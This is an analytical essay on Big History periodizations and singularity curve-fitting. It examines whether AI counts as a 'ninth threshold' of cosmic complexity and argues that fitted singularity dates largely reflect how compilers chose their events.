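# Big History thresholds, energy rate density and the transcension hypothesis: AI as the next step in cosmic complexity

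## Three accounts of cosmic history and the place they give to AI

Big History is the study and teaching of the past as one story, from the Big Bang about 13.8 billion years ago to the present. Big historians usually build the story around rising complexity, as a nearly uniform early universe gave way to stars, then to planets, living cells, animals with brains and human societies. Astronomers call much the same story cosmic evolution, which the historian Steven Dick, formerly of NASA, describes as the master narrative of the universe. Several writers have continued the story beyond the present, saying that machine intelligence comes next and that AI will follow human society much as life followed chemistry.

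Three authors have worked the story out in enough detail to examine: the historian David Christian, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, and the futurist John Smart. All three wrote chapters for Dick and Lupisella's *Cosmos and Culture* (2009), a volume in NASA's history series. They start from largely the same facts but disagree about what those facts amount to, and they differ a good deal about AI.

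### The three schemes

Christian taught one of the first Big History courses, at Macquarie University in Sydney, and set out his scheme in the book *Maps of Time* (2004). Bob Bain, in *An Introduction to Big History*, says Christian coined the phrase "thresholds of increasing complexity" in that book for the moments when existing ingredients, under the right conditions, combine into something with more parts in a new arrangement. Christian and his colleagues use eight thresholds, from the Big Bang to the modern world of fossil fuels, as a periodization, a division of history into stages by chosen turning points. AI is not among the eight. For the next threshold, Christian's *The Ninth Threshold* proposes a "conscious planet", an Earth whose future depends on the deliberate collective decisions of its human inhabitants, and does not mention AI. His later book *Future Stories* does discuss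 AI, though Macquarie University's *How do we prepare for an uncertain future* (2023) lists it as one topic beside human evolution and interstellar travel. Christian has also speculated that people may engineer their own successors, which might be altered humans, clever machines or some mixture.

Chaisson's main statement, *Cosmic Evolution* (2001), treats physical, biological and cultural change as one process driven by flows of energy. He proposes measuring complexity by energy rate density, the energy that passes through a system per second per gram of its mass. In *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* (2014), he reports that this quantity rises, with some overlaps, from galaxies and stars through plants and animals to societies and their machines. He infers in *Energy Flows in Low-Entropy Complex Systems* (2015) that human society and its machines are plausibly the most complex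 things yet found. He expects a further leap beyond humans, but in *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014) he judges that it will probably be no more important, or more troubling, than earlier leaps.

Chaisson therefore agrees only in part with believers in a technological singularity, the supposed moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and history breaks with its past. Amnon Eden, in *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), splits the idea into three premises: acceleration, superintelligence (machine intelligence well beyond the human level) and discontinuity. On Eden's reading, Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity. One of Chaisson's chapters is titled *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*.

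Smart gives AI by far the largest role. He directs the EvoDevo Institute, according to The Trajectory's *John Smart*, a podcast interview about what should come after humanity. His chapter in *Cosmos and Culture* compares the universe to a growing organism, in which most events are unpredictable but a few follow a set course. He places five platforms for computation on that course: physics, chemistry, biology, society and technology, the last of which includes "postbiological" forms of life. *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), published in *Acta Astronautica*, proposes that every sufficiently advanced civilization turns to ever smaller and denser computing and ends in something like a black hole. Smart (2021) recalls in *The Goodness of the Universe* that he first presented the idea to an academic audience at a Royal Society conference in 2010. In this account, AI is a stage of growth,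 like puberty, and a civilization that avoided it would be a developmental failure. Smart calls his framework "speculative philosophy" and drops the hyphen from "evo devo" to distinguish it from evo-devo biology, the established science from which he borrows.

### Complexity and entropy

All three schemes depend on the idea of complexity, which has no generally accepted definition. It roughly means how many different parts a system has and how intricately they work together. Biologists have tried to measure it by counting genes, cell types and links in ecological networks, but Chaisson gives examples of how misleading such counts can be. The lungfish genome has about 133 billion base pairs, the chemical letters of DNA, which is some forty times as many as the roughly 3.2 billion in the human genome. An apple has 57,000 genes, compared with roughly 22,300 in humans. Chaisson thinks measures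 from information theory are no better, since they are hard to define and harder to apply to both a star and a frog.

Chaisson rejects gene counts as a marker of complexity because they put lungfish and apples above people, so he already assumes that people are more complex. Most readers would agree with him. But a measure chosen because it gives the expected ranking is not independent evidence for that ranking, and this applies to any measure, including energy rate density.

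A rise in complexity also looks, at first sight, as if it broke a law of physics. Entropy is a measure of disorder, or more exactly of how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what one can observe of a system. The second law of thermodynamics holds that the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall. It places no such restriction on a part of the system, provided that the rest makes up the difference. Take a gram of water freezing in cold air. It gives off about 334 joules of heat. For heat that moves at a steady temperature, the change in entropy is the heat divided by the absolute temperature:

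ΔS = Q / T

The water, at 273 kelvin, loses about 1.22 joules per kelvin of entropy, and the air, at 263 kelvin, gains about 1.27. Total entropy has therefore increased, even though the ice is more ordered than the water was.

Stars, plants and cities maintain their order by continuously passing energy through themselves and shedding heat into their surroundings. Chaisson pictures them as islands of order in a growing sea of disorder. This physics is undisputed, and it rebuts the objection that rising complexity is impossible. It does not show what causes complexity to rise, though people sometimes suppose it does. Chaisson himself notes that thermodynamics specifies what can happen, not what must.

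### Evolution, development and the Fermi paradox

Smart's scheme depends on distinguishing evolution from development, which people ordinarily blur when they talk about cosmic evolution. He uses "evolution" for processes that are branching, experimental and unpredictable, and "development" for processes that repeatedly converge on the same results. (Biologists use "evolution" more broadly, to include natural selection, which Smart's chapter treats as a product of both.) His standard example is a pair of identical twins. Their fingerprints and fine brain wiring differ because of chance at small scales, but they look alike, mature at similar rates and have similar lifespans because their bodies follow the same program.

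The distinction matters for AI because it affects whether we should expect machine intelligence elsewhere. If machine intelligence is a developmental result, then a rerun of Earth's history, or the history of a similar planet, would produce it too. If it is an evolutionary result in Smart's sense, it might never appear twice. Biologists can tell the two apart in frogs because they have watched many tadpoles develop, but there is only one known case of a technological civilization to study.

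Other civilizations would supply more cases, but we see no sign of any, although many seem to have had time to arise. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. The Milky Way holds around a hundred billion stars and began to form some 12 billion years ago, while the Earth is 4.6 billion years old. A civilization elsewhere in the galaxy could therefore have had a head start of billions of years, long enough to send signals or probes almost anywhere in it. Life or intelligence may be extremely rare, or technological species may destroy themselves or keep quiet. Smart's answer is that they leave by withdrawing into their dense computers. He therefore treats the lack of any sign of them as possible support for *The transcension hypothesis*, though it also fits the other explanations.

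### Adams, Teilhard and Sagan

None of these ideas is new. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams tried to express the acceleration of history as a formula. He supposed that the length of each phase, in years, is the square root of the length of the previous one. He gave the mechanical age 300 years, ending in 1900, so the electrical age would last about seventeen years and its successor about four. Human thought would then reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. Smart lists Adams among the forerunners of the singularity.

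Pierre Teilhard de Chardin (1881–1955), a French Jesuit and paleontologist, believed the rise in complexity was heading toward a final state. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, which the Church kept from print in his lifetime, he described a layer of thought forming around the Earth as human beings came into closer contact. He called it the noosphere and expected it to converge on a final unity, the Omega Point, which he identified with Christ. Teilhard asked his readers to take the book purely as a scientific treatise, but few scientists have done so. He still influenced the later schemes. Smart, for example, takes from him the phrase "cosmic embryogenesis", which likens the universe to an embryo.

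The astronomer Carl Sagan did more than either to make the story popular. His Cosmic Calendar of 1977 compresses the history of the universe into a single year. At the currently accepted age of the universe, each second represents about 440 years, and the five thousand years of written history take up roughly the last eleven seconds of December 31. The calendar is a teaching device, not a forecast. Smart nevertheless cites it in support of a smoothly accelerating emergence of intelligence. This reads much more into the calendar, since the apparent acceleration depends partly on which events Sagan chose to include.

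### Four claims and a test

Arguments in this tradition often conflate four claims: that complexity has risen, that its rise follows a law, that AI is the next step, and that this step is safe or good. None of these claims implies the next, so each needs its own evidence.

It is hard to deny that complexity, in any ordinary sense of the word, has risen since the Big Bang, because the early universe held little besides hydrogen and helium. Whether it has risen over the history of life is less clear. The biologist Daniel McShea looked for a general trend in animal fossils and found the evidence indecisive.

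A rise also doesn't show that there is a law behind it. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould compared the history of life to a random walk that starts beside a wall. The wall is the complexity of bacteria, below which nothing can live. Some lineages will end up far from the wall by chance, and average complexity will increase, although nothing pushes any lineage in that direction. Establishing a law would require a mechanism that drives the rise, or a regularity that holds in cases that weren't used to find it.

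Even if there is a law that complexity tends to increase, it would not be enough to establish that AI comes next. Christian looks at the same past and picks a planet under collective human management as the next step. Chaisson holds that his data show no direction, purpose or plan.

The earlier steps in cosmic history offer little reassurance about safety, because some of them destroyed existing life. An impact 66 million years ago made room for mammals, including our ancestors, by wiping out the dinosaurs. The mechanism Chaisson proposes works partly by driving some systems to destruction and extinction. A record of outcomes also cannot by itself establish whether they were good. In *Our Cosmic Heritage*, a statement of personal belief, Chaisson writes that cosmic evolution "mandates" a global ethics and a planetary culture. Both may well be desirable, but that conclusion requires a premise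 about what is worth wanting, which a description of what stars and cells have done does not supply.

Two questions help in assessing all four claims. The first is which observations would count against a claim. These make up its empirical content, and a claim compatible with every possible observation has none. The second is whether the author could have told a different story equally well if events had gone otherwise.

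Adams does rather well on the first count because his prediction could be tested. He gave a date for thought to reach its limit, and the arrival of quantum mechanics a few years later showed that he was wrong. The thresholds don't offer a similar test. Bain compares them with the Big History of Walter Alvarez, a geologist who helped to discover the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Alvarez covers many of the same events but groups them under cosmos, Earth, life and humanity, and stresses rare accidents that nobody could have foreseen. The same facts can therefore support an account of rising complexity or one of improbable luck. If the asteroid had missed, humans might not exist, but the events up to that point could still be divided into thresholds. This is not a fault in a course for students, which needs chapters of some kind, and Christian readily admits that he could have chosen many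 more turning points, but the list alone is no basis for a forecast.

Chaisson and Smart make claims that evidence could more easily contradict. A plainly simple system with a very high energy flow per gram would be evidence against Chaisson's account, provided that he and his critics agreed beforehand on what counts as simple. A galaxy full of ancient civilizations still broadcasting by radio would be evidence against Smart's.

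## Christian's eight thresholds and the proposals for a ninth

Christian numbers his thresholds from one to eight, so it is natural to ask what the ninth might be. The school version of his course has students propose one, and AI is an obvious candidate. Whether AI qualifies depends on what makes something a threshold and on how Christian arrived at eight.

### The list and its criteria

| Threshold | When | What was new |
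|---|---|---|
| 1. The Big Bang | 13.8 billion years ago | The universe itself |
| 2. Stars | More than 13 billion years ago | Lasting objects with structure and a steady output of energy |
| 3. Heavier elements | From the deaths of the first large stars onward | Chemistry |
| 4. The Sun and Earth | About 4.5 billion years ago | A chemically rich, rocky planet |
| 5. Life | About 3.8 billion years ago | Cells that maintain and copy themselves |
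| 6. *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 to 300,000 years ago | Knowledge that builds up over generations |
| 7. Agriculture | 10,000 to 11,000 years ago | Far more food from the same land |
| 8. The modern world | 200 to 300 years ago | Fossil fuels and worldwide exchange |

Some of these dates have shifted. In *Big History*, the 2008 guidebook to his recorded lectures, Christian put the Big Bang at about 13 billion years ago. The dates for the three human thresholds come from *Profiling ‘Threshold 9’*, an essay by Voros, a physicist turned futurist who uses the list to think about energy.

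The course has three criteria for a threshold: ingredients, "Goldilocks" (just-right) conditions and new complexity. The OER Project's *Threshold 9 Card*, a worksheet from the current version, has a box for each. The Big History Project's *Mini-Thresholds of Life*, from an earlier version, adds that the result should have emergent properties, meaning qualities the ingredients lacked.

Stars are a simple case. The ingredients were hydrogen, helium and gravity. Where the gas was slightly denser than average, gravity squeezed it until it became hot enough for nuclear fusion. Unlike a cloud of cold hydrogen, the resulting stars shone for millions or billions of years. Christian also thinks that each threshold is harder to cross than the last. In a talk that the Big History Project uses in its course, he says that complex things become more fragile and the conditions they need become more stringent.

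### Applying the criteria to life and to AI

In the Big History Project's *How did life begin and change?*, Christian applies the criteria to the fifth threshold, life. The ingredients are mainly carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, with a little phosphorus and sulfur. A rocky planet has all of these. Life also needs a moderate supply of energy, because too much breaks large molecules apart and too little leaves atoms uncombined. Finally, it needs a liquid, above all water, because atoms in a gas move too fast to link up easily and atoms in a solid are stuck in place.

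The early Earth met these conditions, and Christian thinks cracks in the ocean floor, where heat and chemicals seep up, met them best. Amino acids and nucleotides, the building blocks of proteins and DNA, form fairly easily in such places. He says joining them into long chains is not too hard either. No one has yet explained how the chains ended up inside membranes, as working cells.

Life easily passes the test of novelty. Cells take in energy to maintain themselves, reproduce, and pass on instructions that natural selection can alter, and no rock or star does all of that. Chemistry explains why each of the Goldilocks conditions for life helps, but nobody knows whether together they are enough, because nobody knows how many other planets have met them and stayed lifeless.

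The ingredients of present-day AI are computer chips, electricity, learning algorithms and an enormous store of digitized human writing. The conditions include factories able to make very fine circuits, cheap power, investors willing to pay for both, and an internet where billions of people had already written. These conditions are narrow and easily disrupted, which fits Christian's remark about later thresholds. AI is a clearer case than life in one respect, because engineers built these systems and can build them again, so there is no unexplained step like the one from molecules to cells.

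Novelty is harder to judge. Current AI systems hold conversations, write software and do mathematical research, which none of their ingredients could do alone, so they meet the course's definition of emergence. But a steam engine also does something its separate parts cannot, and the course treats steam engines as part of the eighth threshold.

AI may differ from a steam engine because it affects collective learning, which Christian considers the defining human ability. Through collective learning, people share information so precisely, and in such volume, that knowledge accumulates faster than it is lost. Chimpanzees also learn from one another, so the sixth threshold marks a difference of degree that grew large enough to have far-reaching effects. Machines that discover things and pass them to other machines without human involvement might be another such difference. They might equally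 be an improved tool for human collective learning, as printing was. The criteria can't settle this because they don't specify how large or how independent a new property has to be.

The course calls lesser steps "mini-thresholds" and divides the later history of life into six of them, starting with photosynthesis. Photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, killed some species and made others possible, yet the course ranks it below farming. The three criteria don't explain why, so on the same evidence AI could be a ninth threshold or a mini-threshold within the eighth.

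It is also unclear when an AI threshold would fall. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of a book on intelligence, describes the usual story of AI as having three eras, with machines below, at, and then above the human level. One could put a threshold at either boundary between these eras. But Christian's criteria do not include a comparison with humans, and the threshold for life does not depend on cells outperforming what came before them.

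### How Christian made the list

Bain traces the thresholds to *Maps of Time*, but the Dutch big historian Fred Spier, who worked closely with Christian in the 1990s, disputes this. In *Thresholds of Increasing Complexity in Big History* (2022), Spier writes that they do not appear in *Maps of Time* and that Christian introduced them in the recorded lectures, released around 2008. Bill Gates heard the lectures and proposed a school course, which Christian launched in March 2011 with a TED talk presenting the eight thresholds. Spier had e-mailed objections that January. He says that he got no reply and that the project did not consult him again.

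Spier is not neutral, because *Complexity in Big History* (Spier, 2011) had already proposed an alternative that explains complexity by energy flowing through matter within favorable limits. The Goldilocks idea in Christian's course also comes from him. But anyone can check his objections against the list.

Spier's main complaint is that Christian gives no rule for what counts as a threshold. In physics, a threshold is a value above which something happens. The formation of heavier elements fits this definition well, since it requires definite temperatures and pressures inside a star. No one can state such a value for life, humans or farming, and no one knows what conditions, if any, preceded the Big Bang. Spier also lists events that Christian could have included, among them the move of life onto land, the use of fire, the first states and the spread of networked computers. The last omission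 matters for AI because anyone who counts AI as a threshold, but not computers and the internet, will have to explain the difference.

Spier objects as well to the way the list narrows. The first three thresholds concern the whole universe, the fourth our solar system, and the rest a single planet. The last three are about humans (Spier says four, but the list has three). Suppose that human history began seven million years ago, around the time our ancestors separated from those of the other apes. Its share of the time since the Big Bang is then

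7 million / 13.8 billion ≈ 0.05 percent

and it gets three of the eight thresholds, or 37.5 percent.

In *Review and Analysis of Big History Periodization Approaches*, a 2023 reply written with David LePoire of Argonne National Laboratory, Solis argues that any big history has to narrow in this way because we know far more about the Earth than about anywhere else. This is a fair defense of a history but not of a forecast, because a list that follows one planet from its fifth entry onward can't show what usually happens next on planets with life.

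Spier's other major objection is that the list of thresholds includes only increases in complexity and omits losses such as the fall of empires, the loss of knowledge, and the extinction of species. Solis and LePoire reply that the overall rise has continued despite such losses. The extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs removed about 75 percent of species, and the number recovered within three to five million years. That is quick in geological terms, but it is roughly ten times as long as our species has existed. A trend can be real at that scale without helping us predict the next few centuries.

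Christian has called the number eight a convenience. According to Spier, advocates of the thresholds generally conceded in private that the choice was arbitrary but said that it worked well in class. The eighth threshold was the "Modern Revolution" in Christian's 2011 talk. In his book *Origin Story* (2018) it became the Anthropocene, the age of human dominance over the Earth, starting in the twentieth century, although the book's timeline still lists the fossil fuel revolution as the eighth.

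Other writers tend to pick out much the same events as Christian. Aunger (2024), in *On Trends and Periods in Big History*, compared seven schemes and found eleven stages that at least three of them share. These include seven of Christian's eight thresholds, all except the Big Bang. Writers agree far less about the rule that makes these events important, and forecasting the next one would require that rule.

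### Other lists and what they put next

Chaisson divides the past into seven epochs: particulate, galactic, stellar, planetary, chemical, biological and cultural. Voros notes that a website based on Chaisson's work adds an eighth, called "future evolution". Farming and industry do not have their own epochs. By that standard, AI looks like a late event in the cultural epoch, though one could move it to the eighth if machines continued without humans.

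Robert Aunger, a professor of evolutionary public health, proposed a stricter rule in *A rigorous periodization of ‘big’ history* (2007), which defines the major transitions by step changes in how systems handle energy. In his account, each transition begins with a new way of capturing energy, which makes a new kind of structure possible. A new means of control then keeps that structure stable. AI is not a source of energy, so if it belongs in this sequence, it is probably in the last step, as a means of controlling an industrial society that already exists. Of the seven schemes Aunger compares, only his own lists an information revolution among the stages already reached.

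LePoire puts the steps in a different order, arguing that new ways of storing and transmitting information come first and that structures able to capture more energy follow. On this view, AI could well open a new stage. Aunger points out that the two accounts contradict each other and that past transitions could show which is right. Such a test would help the argument about AI more than another list of thresholds would, because it might favor one account over the other on evidence unrelated to AI.

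In a 2023 paper in the Journal of Big History, Gregg Henriques and Tyler Volk call Christian's thresholds mostly educational anchor points and propose a "Big History 2.0". They follow a single line in which particles combine into atoms, atoms into molecules, and eventually cells into animals and people into states. They leave out stars and planets because these are collections of things, not steps on the line that leads to us. The natural next step on this line would be a union of states, and AI would not be a step.

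Henriques and Volk also recognize larger breaks, which occur when a new kind of evolution starts. Each kind requires something that varies, is copied, and survives selectively, such as genes in life, learned behavior in animals, and ideas in culture. They say that an evolution of technology outside the human body is now under way, "for better or worse". AI might belong here, but to count as a break of its own it would presumably need some variation and selection that did not depend on human choices. Henriques and Volk leave the matter open to debate.

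Even the start of the present stage depends on the rule. Solis and LePoire observe that someone who cares most about information might choose 1948, for the transistor and the founding of information theory, while someone who cares about combination might choose 1945, for the United Nations. AI looks like a continuation of the present stage if that stage began in 1948, but more like a departure if it began with coal.

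### The candidates for a ninth threshold

Christian's *Origin Story* lists a possible ninth threshold, "a sustainable world order?" His later article for the OER Project proposes a conscious planet. He lists its ingredients, which include a living planet on which one species has become powerful enough to change the planet deliberately. The conditions are that members of that species can pool their knowledge and work together on a planetary scale. He compares the Earth to a human body. Most of what happens in a body is unconscious, but a person can decide to lift an arm. In the same way, humanity might make a few large decisions while tides and mountains carry on as before.

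As a description of the present, this combines two claims, that humans have become powerful enough to alter the planet and that humanity is starting to act as one agent. Christian's examples support the first claim but give much weaker support to the second, which is what would be new. Billions of people already make conscious decisions that together affect the planet, but nobody chose the combined effects, such as a warmer climate. Christian offers no guarantee that humanity will act as one agent, though he personally believes that the ninth threshold will turn out well.

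After finishing *Future Stories* (2022), Christian set out three broad futures. In the first, a technology that people fail to control, such as nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, causes a collapse. In the second, growth slows to a level the planet can sustain, and the conscious planet develops. In the third, humans and their descendants spread beyond the Earth. He expects the real future to mix all three.

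None of these futures includes AI as a threshold, but something like it appears at the end of the second. Christian doubts that the stable phase would last more than a few centuries, or perhaps a millennium or two, because he expects people to be engineering their own successors by then. The conscious planet would thus be a fairly short stage, and machines might follow it. If machines capable of succeeding us arrive before humanity has learned to act together, however, they may end up making the large decisions, and the planet would not be the human-run one that Christian describes.

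Voros defines the ninth threshold as the time when fossil fuels are no longer the main power source of human societies, a mirror image of the eighth. This definition has the advantage of being measurable. He then takes four general types of future from the futurist James Dator: continued growth, collapse, a society disciplined by some overriding value or limit, and transformation. He argues that continued growth cannot last without an energy breakthrough that no one can count on. The future he considers most probable is a slow descent, over decades to centuries, toward a society with less energy and therefore less complexity.

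Voros wrote during the debate over "peak oil", and solar power has become much cheaper since, which weakens his case for a descent but not his definition. If he is right, the ninth threshold of increasing complexity could be a decrease in complexity. AI would appear in his scheme only under transformation, where he places the technological singularity, and a society short of energy might not be able to run much AI.

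Proposals that name AI are so far the least developed. *Complexity & the Future*, a lesson in the OER Project's current course, asks teachers "Could AI be the next threshold?" and links to a discussion of the historian Yuval Noah Harari without arguing either way. In the teachers' thread *AI and the Future*, Nussen shared an interview with Harari about AI, and a colleague suggested using it to open the unit on the ninth threshold. The Danish investor and author Lars Tvede goes further in *What'll be humans' role in next complexity cascade* (2025). Much like Christian, he describes moments when simple elements combine and produce new properties. He holds that another is under way now, an idea he develops in the book *Hyperintelligence*.

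To make a convincing case for AI as the ninth threshold, a proponent would have to specify which new property matters, why it matters more than photosynthesis or the computer, and what would show that the threshold had not been crossed. The most promising candidate is knowledge that accumulates without passing through human minds, because Christian already uses the accumulation of knowledge to explain why humans count as a threshold. Researchers could look for it by checking how much of what machines discover is used by other machines before any person understands it. But this would be an argument about AI, and its strength would not depend on the numbering of the earlier thresholds.

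### A teaching device and its limits

Christian told Solis and LePoire that he had divided the past into thresholds only for teaching. They think the practice is justified, since people understand a long story better in pieces, and geologists and historians also divide up time. Teaching the course in stages also lets an astronomer cover stars and a biologist cover cells. Aunger rates the testability of Christian's scheme as low, but grants that Christian was writing history in the humanities tradition, not proposing a scientific theory.

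This defense succeeds because a syllabus doesn't need a rule for choosing thresholds. Without such a rule, though, the thresholds can't support a forecast about AI.

A periodization can still suggest useful comparisons for thinking about the future. Voros, for example, points out that the move from foraging to farming was gradual and possibly unwelcome, and wonders whether the move away from fossil fuels will be the same. The three criteria are also a reasonable checklist. For example, it is worth asking which conditions AI depends on, and how easily they could fail, whether or not AI is a threshold.

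A periodization can't identify the next turning point in advance, because people choose turning points by looking back. An observer a billion years ago with a complete record of the first five thresholds could have seen that new things sometimes appear when conditions are right. But the observer could not have predicted from that record that humans would appear, or that hundreds of millions of years of animals would count for less than ten thousand years of farming. Solis and LePoire admit that future historians may choose some event whose importance nobody foresaw over today's favorite candidates.

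The list also gives no date for a ninth threshold. Nearly four billion years separate the fifth threshold from the sixth, and about ten thousand separate the seventh from the eighth. Christian derives no formula from these intervals, but other writers have fitted curves to the dates of turning points.

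## Curves fitted to the dates of turning points

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis made a list of turning points in which two billion years separate the origin of life from the first cells with nuclei, about six thousand years separate farming from the wheel, and 45 years separate the transistor from the Internet. If the gaps keep shrinking in proportion, they reach zero on a particular date. Several writers have calculated that date, and some big historians take it as the date of Christian's ninth threshold.

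### From a list to a date

The method starts with a list of major events. Dividing 1 by the number of years from each event to the next gives a rate in events per year. Modis dates farming to 11,000 years ago and the next event, the wheel and writing, to 4,907 years ago, so the rate at the time of farming is one event per 6,093 years. The last step is to fit a curve to the rates.

The type of curve matters a great deal. An exponential curve grows by a fixed percentage each year and never becomes infinite. A hyperbola does become infinite, at a date that mathematicians call a singularity:

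y = C / (t* − t)

Here y is the rate, t is the year, C is a constant and t* is the year of the singularity. The rate doubles whenever the time left before t* halves.

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov found that each phase on his own list was about 2.67 times shorter than the one before, as Korotayev (2017) reports in *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*. At that ratio, a phase of 1,000 years would be followed by phases of about 375, 140 and 53 years, and even an endless series of phases would fit into 1,000 / (1 − 1/2.67), or about 1,600 years. The singularity is the date at which such a series would end, which for Panov's list was 2004.

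### The lists and the fits

Modis published his list in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), drawing on thirteen sets of milestones from scientific sources. The inventor Ray Kurzweil reprinted it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), leaving out the Big Bang and starting with the Milky Way. Kurzweil called the acceleration exponential and put his own singularity in 2045. Panov's list, which he presented in Moscow in 2003, runs from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991.

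Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted the same type of equation to both lists. He used a computer to find the singularity date that gave the best fit, and he let the exponent on the time remaining until that date differ from 1, its value for a true hyperbola.

| List | Events | Best-fitting rate | R² | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis–Kurzweil | 27 | 2.054 / (2029 − t)^1.003 | 0.9989 | 2029 |
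| Panov | 20 | 1.886 / (2027 − t)^1.01 | 0.9991 | 2027 |

R² is the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, so both fits are nearly perfect. The equation for the Modis–Kurzweil list gives a rate of about one major event per billion years at two billion years before the singularity, one per millennium at two thousand years, and one per century at two hundred years. It predicts a gap of about 5,370 years for the start of farming, not far from the 6,093 on the list. Korotayev admits that he seriously doubted the choice and dating of the events, and that the closeness of the fits changed his mind.

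### How choosing the events can produce the curve

A near-perfect fit is less impressive than it looks, because a common habit of choosing events would produce it anyway. Suppose that someone picks one important event from a billion years ago, one from a hundred million years ago, one from ten million, and so on down to ten years ago. The first gap is 900 million years, which is 90 percent of the billion years then remaining before the present. The next is 90 million years, again 90 percent of what remained. With x for the number of years before the present, the rate at every event is

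y = 1 / (0.9x) ≈ 1.11 / x

This is a hyperbola whose exponent and R² are both exactly 1. It plots as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and its singularity falls at the present. The result depends only on the spacing of the events.

The same habit would produce a list that converges on the present in any year. Someone choosing events this way in 1900 would have picked ones from about 1,000, 100 and 10 years earlier. The last two could have been Alessandro Volta's battery of 1800 and Heinrich Hertz's discovery of radio waves in the late 1880s. Henry Adams's date for the limit of thought was likewise only a few years in his future.

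Real lists are only slightly less regular than this. On the Modis–Kurzweil list, each gap takes up between 34 and 75 percent of the time then remaining before 2029, with an average of about 52 percent. If every gap took up exactly half, the constant would be 1/0.5, or 2, close to Korotayev's 2.054. The constant therefore reflects how finely the compiler divided the past.

The wide range of the data also accounts for much of the high R². The largest rate on the list is more than a hundred million times the smallest, and this kind of fit uses the logarithms of the rates. A curve that was typically off by a factor of two would still have an R² of about 0.98.

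The singularity date depends almost entirely on the last few turning points in the list. Moving it from 2029 to 2045 lengthens the time from the start of farming to the singularity by about 0.15 percent, but the time from 1950 by 20 percent. The entries from billions of years ago barely affect the date, though they make the curve look like a law of nature.

Korotayev has since conceded much of this for a related case. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev 2024) applies his method to the early universe, where the rate of new developments falls over time. He got an R² of 0.999996, judged it too good, and explained that such a fit follows from the type of data and the definition of the rate. When each event comes far later than the one before, the gap between them is almost the same as the later event's age. He then tested whether the events are spaced in a geometric sequence,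 each a fixed multiple of the last, and got an R² of 0.97 for ten events. But the imaginary list of billions, hundreds of millions and tens of millions would also pass that test perfectly, so the test does not remove the problem.

### Recent events and independent lists

People also know more about recent events and divide them more finely. Three of Modis's 27 milestones fall in the twentieth century. None falls between 430 and 210 million years ago, although the largest known mass extinction happened then. A single milestone covers the Cambrian explosion, the first trees and the first reptiles, which span some two hundred million years.

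Even the dates of well-known events are partly a matter of choice. In Modis's early list, *Homo sapiens* appears 555,000 years ago and people domesticate fire 325,000 years ago. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), Modis puts *Homo sapiens* at 300,000 years ago and fire at 700,000. This reverses the order of the two events, but both lists still give smooth curves.

Korotayev's best reply is that two people working separately arrived at the same equation. Modis worked in Geneva from Western sources and Panov in Moscow from mostly Russian ones. They shared no sources, and neither knew of the other's list. Kurzweil's list is Modis's, so it does not count as a third case. The two lists also differ in the events they include. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match. Across the full lists, only the origin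 of life has the same name and date in both.

This rules out copying but not a shared habit of dividing the past more finely toward the present. Both men were looking back from about the year 2000, and anyone with that habit will get a similar curve from almost any events. The mismatch between the lists counts against Korotayev. If the history of life had a definite series of turning points, two careful compilers should mostly have found the same ones. They found different events with the same spacing, as one would expect if the spacing came from the compilers.

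The agreement also does not extend to all authors. In their introduction to a special issue of the Journal of Big History (2024), LePoire, Korotayev and Grinin mention one author whose phases shorten by a factor of about 4.67 and another who uses about 15. They conclude that the field needs better-defined criteria.

### Population and the inflection point

One hyperbola in this literature does not depend on anyone's choice of events. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues showed in *Science* that world population had followed such a curve for nearly two thousand years. Their singularity was Friday, November 13, 2026. In Korotayev's simplified version, the population in millions is

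N = 215,000 / (2027 − t)

For 1960 this gives 3.2 billion people, close to the actual three billion. There is also a plausible mechanism, since more people produce more inventions, which can feed more people.

But population began to fall away from the curve in the early 1970s. For 2025 the formula gives 107.5 billion people, about thirteen times the real number. Von Foerster's Friday has now passed without the predicted doomsday.

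Korotayev draws on this case to interpret his own dates. He takes the singularity as the sign of an inflection point, where a long acceleration turns into a slowdown, and does not expect technology to speed up without limit around 2029. He argues that the slowdown began decades ago, citing research on weaker economic and technological growth. In *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle* (2017), Akop Nazaretyan takes the singularity more literally and expects a crucial turning point for the planet near the middle of the century.

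Korotayev's reading is more sensible, because nothing physical becomes infinite, but it makes the date much less informative. A hyperbola has no inflection point, so the fit can't show when the turn comes. For population, the turn came more than fifty years before the calculated date.

### Modis's own doubts

Modis, whose list Kurzweil made famous, never believed in the singularity. He assumes that all his milestones are equally important and that importance is the complexity an event adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The complexity added is then

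ΔC = I / ΔT

where I is the same for every milestone and ΔT is the gap that follows it. In 2002 he fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off. He preferred the logistic and concluded that complexity was already growing at its fastest. The early part of an S-curve looks much like a runaway, and *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that one can read his data either way.

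About twenty years later, Modis checked his forecast in an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. He reported that the exponential curve had predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none had appeared. The logistic curve put the next one around 2033. His 2026 paper counts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023, fifteen years after the exponential curve's first date and ten years before the logistic curve's. Neither forecast did well, though this assessment depends on Modis's judgment of what counts as a milestone, which excludes smartphones, for instance.

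The 2026 paper fits a bell-shaped curve to thirteen milestones, from fire to the Internet, with an R² of 0.980. AI, the fourteenth milestone, is near the peak. The next milestone should come around 2050 and add less complexity than AI. Modis calls the choice of milestones subjective and the approach a rough guide. The decline is still a forecast, because the last three gaps between milestones on his list (46, 46 and 28 years) have not begun to lengthen. Like the singularity dates, the peak falls within the author's lifetime.

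### Acceleration that researchers measure directly

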